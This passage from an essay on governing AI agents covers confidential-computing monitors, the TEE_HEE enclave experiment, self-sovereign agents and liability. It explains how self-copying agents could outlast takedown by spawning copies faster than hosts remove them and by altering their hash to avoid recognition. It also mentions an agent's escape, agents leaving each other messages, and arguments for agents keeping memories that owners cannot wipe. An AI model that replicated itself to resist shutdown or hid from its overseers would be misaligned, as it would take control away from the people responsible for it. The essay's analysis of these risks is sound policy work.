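CORDE protects users from their provider. It wouldn't protect the victims of the fake invoices, because only the person sending those emails could read their log entries. Private Safety Processing would at least notify the provider that something was wrong, but it would also send the wrongdoer a full alert, which might help them avoid triggering another.

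The last column of the table matters as much as the alerts. A provider that can change the monitor on its own can later extend its alerts from fraud to copyright or political speech, but if customers can veto changes, a wrongdoer can refuse a stricter monitor. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to publish each change in advance and let customers accept it or leave, though this is too slow when someone discovers a new attack. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

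### An agent with its own password

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it works without a person supervising it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it earns, manages and spends enough to keep itself running.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
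- Adaptive capability: it can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

TEE_HEE, an experiment by members of Nous Research, Teleport and Flashbots, tested a small part of this by trying to prove that only a program controlled an account on X (formerly Twitter). The developers gave an enclave the passwords to the X account and an email account. Software in the enclave checked that nobody could recover the email account by other means, then replaced both passwords with ones it had generated. It linked the X account to that email address, deleted any linked phone number and connected apps, and ended all other logins. It also created the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent then posted every thirty minutes.

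Right after the password change, the enclave produced an attestation report that named the account. Anyone could compare the report with the public code and conclude that the developers no longer had the password. After seven days, the software revealed the credentials to the developers so they could recover the account.

This is stronger evidence of independence than a developer's promise. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes an earlier agent, Truth Terminal, as managing its own X account and wallet. It obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. But Nous Research points out that a person had to copy Truth Terminal's output to X, and followers couldn't tell whether that person had changed it. However, TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the enclave, so whoever ran the model could have written TEE_HEE's posts.

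### Can the host still switch it off?

TEE_HEE's developers couldn't read its password, but they could stop it by unplugging the one machine it ran on, since enclaves don't guarantee availability. X could also have stopped TEE_HEE by suspending its account, and the model's provider could have done so by refusing its requests. Hu and colleagues define sovereignty as control that no higher power can override, and by that definition TEE_HEE wasn't sovereign.

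Stopping an agent can leave its owner unable to recover what it controls. If the only copy of a wallet key is in the enclave's memory, cutting the power destroys access to the money. It also destroys evidence of what the agent was doing. An owner like the accountancy can keep a spare key so that it can still reach the money. It can also set the enclave to request permission from the firm's own server every hour and shut down if it doesn't receive it. The firm can then stop the agent even if the host won't cooperate, though a failure of the firm's server would also stop it.

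Copies make an agent much harder to stop. Suppose an agent rents machines from many hosts and sends each one its software, keys and memory. Switching off one machine removes one copy. Qu and colleagues express the condition for survival as:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

An agent's spread depends on how quickly it starts working copies and how quickly others remove them. Suppose, for illustration, that for each existing copy, there are 0.3 new copies and 0.2 removals a day. The average number of copies then grows about twentyfold in thirty days. Early action is far more effective than late action because a small family of copies may still die out by chance. If copies start and stop independently at these rates, a family that begins with one copy has a 0.2/0.3, or about 67%, chance of dying out. For a family that begins with ten, the chance is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

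In practice, removals wouldn't be independent. If every copy uses the same model provider or the same wallet, one company's decision or one empty account could stop them all. Enclaves make removal harder, because hosts can't look inside to recognise a copy. A host could demand an attestation report and reject the agent's hash, but the agent could get a new hash by changing one character of its software. Accepting only approved hashes would work better, but it would turn away many legitimate customers.

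The agent also has to pay for its copies. Qu and colleagues require its expected income to cover the costs of the model, tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This doesn't show that an agent could cover its costs for a year while websites try to block automated accounts. Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but identity checks, fraud against the agents and changing markets are obstacles.

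An agent that no one can inspect can still be stopped if it runs on a single machine, and no one has shown that having many copies would make it unstoppable. If agents become able to fund and copy themselves, hosts, model providers and payment services will have to cooperate to stop them, because no single host could do so alone.

### Who pays for the damage?

If a self-sovereign agent defrauds the bakery, the bakery needs someone to sue. Courts currently look to the people and companies behind the software. In 2025, for example, a US judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Holding someone liable becomes harder when an agent has copied and changed itself for years and its developer is anonymous.

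Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal personality, like a company's, so that a court could fine them or require insurance. They warn that full personality could shield people who release harmful agents on purpose. They prefer to let courts freeze or seize an agent's money while still holding developers and others who profit from the agent liable. But seizing cryptocurrency usually requires the key, which an enclave could hide from a court as effectively as from a host. Courts would have more success going through exchanges and other companies that handle the money.

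*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp". AI agents would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate, so someone defrauded by a contract could trace it to the company and its owners.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make agents respond to the law. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so it has a reason to avoid fines and to share the A-corp's certificate only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that share it carelessly should lose their assets and disappear. This prediction comes from economic theory, and it is weaker for an A-corp that has little money to lose. Compulsory insurance would help. A bigger problem is that an anonymous developer won't register an agent,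 and Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

### Letting operators look

The best case for inspection by the operator begins with the businesses that receive fake invoices, since they never signed a contract with the operator, and it may be the only party that could see the fraud and stop it. Inspection can also catch behavior that nobody anticipated. Monitors are built to detect patterns that somebody thought of beforehand, but OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that its existing tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI noticed because it was watching closely. An investigator who can read the full record can look for things that no monitor was programmed to detect.

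The accountancy's clients could object that they never agreed to let a hosting company read their payrolls. Every employee with access is another person an attacker can bribe or trick, and a court can order the company to hand over files it can read. If an investigator copies the florist's letter about her illness and she uses her right to erasure, that copy has to be erased too. Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they see. Before July's escape, an OpenAI team had seen an agent leaving messages for others and had done nothing.

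A supporter can reply that hosts could open a file only after a specific alert and with a second person's approval, and that a system like CORDE could record what they saw. These limits would answer much of the objection about abuse but not the one about consent, since clients would learn of the inspection afterwards, if at all. Full inspection is easiest to justify when a laboratory tests its own agents, because no client's secrets are at stake and the agents' behaviour is least predictable. It is harder to justify for an established firm's tax files, where it would expose the private information of people who have done nothing to invite suspicion.

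### Letting only a verified monitor look

Supporters of narrow monitoring can point out that a host rarely needs to see a sandbox's contents. To stop the fake invoices, it needs only a category and a severity indicating that an agent is probably committing fraud. Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without making it normal for staff to read users' data. The accountancy can check the limit on what the host sees, and the people outside get some protection.

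Sceptics can fairly point to the error rates. A host that sees only "fraud, high" can't tell a criminal from an accountant writing to warn clients about fake invoices. To show that it was innocent, the accountant's firm would have to reveal the papers the system was meant to protect. An agent inside the enclave could review the case and report its reasons without revealing the papers, much as CORDE's investigator did, but it could make the same mistake as the monitor. Human review with the customer's permission therefore has to remain possible, and an alert alone shouldn't be enough to cut a firm off on the day a return is due.

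If customers can delete their request history, they can also delete the evidence a monitor needs to detect patterns over months. The monitor could keep short labels, such as "requested bank details from a stranger", and discard them after a fixed time. The right to erasure would still cover any label that identifies a client.

Even so, this seems the best of the three positions for the accountancy, provided the firm can see every alert and staff at the host can't secretly widen the monitor's scope. Its weakness is the quality of today's monitors, which may improve with better models, whereas better models wouldn't add privacy to a system that gives staff the raw text.

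### Letting agents keep something of their own

The third position treats the agent as a party with interests, or at least goals, of its own. Imagine that the accountancy hires its agent much as it would a contractor. During the job, the agent does what the accountants ask. If it objects, its only option is to end the job and hand over its work in good order. It keeps a private memory of its dealings with the firm and consults it before accepting the next job. The firm may know what is in that memory but can't wipe it. The agent pays for its own computing from its wages, and an independent body holds the model's weights in trust so that neither the developer nor the agent can secretly change or copy them.

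This arrangement keeps some oversight. A separate monitor reports extreme harm to the independent body, and the user has to approve any lesson from the firm's work before it reaches the agent's general memory. Supporters think the freedom to refuse makes the agent's agreement more informative. They also want to protect the agent in case it has experiences that matter morally.

A related argument for legal freedoms applies even if agents have no experiences. Suppose developers build agents whose goals differ from ours but that lack the power to take what they want by force. Shutting down every agent that reveals such a goal gives agents a reason to hide their goals. If agents can instead own property and make contracts, they can pursue many goals openly, and they have something to lose by breaking the law. For example, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible could buy them.

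Critics answer that granting agents rights would shift the conflict without ending it. An agent allowed to own property could still gain more by stealing, so it would have a reason to deceive whenever it expected to get away with it. Many people refrain from fraud because they care what others think of them, and an AI agent might not care. Supporters reply that people with very different aims trade peacefully under laws that make cooperation worthwhile, and that society could grant agents limited rights while keeping strong controls.

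That reply depends on detection, because a fine deters an agent only if someone can discover what it did and identify it. Private memory and private money make both harder. The argument for property is therefore much stronger when the agent's accounts are open to inspection, as a company's are, though the agent might still keep some privacy in other matters.

Consent is a problem for both the people the agent remembers and the agent itself. The accountants could agree to an agent that never forgets them, but their clients and the clients' employees haven't agreed to anything. The agent's own agreement may mean little, because its developer trained its preferences and could have trained it to accept nearly every job. Independent auditors could test whether an agent ever refuses, but training could also produce refusals.

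The florist's right to erasure rules out the memory as currently proposed, because the law makes no exception for an agent's attachment to its memories. A rule like the one from September could also persist in a memory that the firm can't reset.

These considerations would weigh differently if deleting an agent's memory harmed the agent. Qu and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that today's language models are self-conscious. That doesn't settle whether deletion harms them, because an agent could perhaps have experiences that matter without being self-conscious, and there is no agreed test. An independent body could, at little cost, keep an archive of deleted memories that the agent's users can't search, so that a memory could be restored later. For the accountancy's agent, the archive would have to leave out the clients' personal data, which makes up most of the agent's memory.

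Moral status wouldn't exempt an agent from oversight, just as it doesn't exempt accountants from having to show their books to the tax authority.
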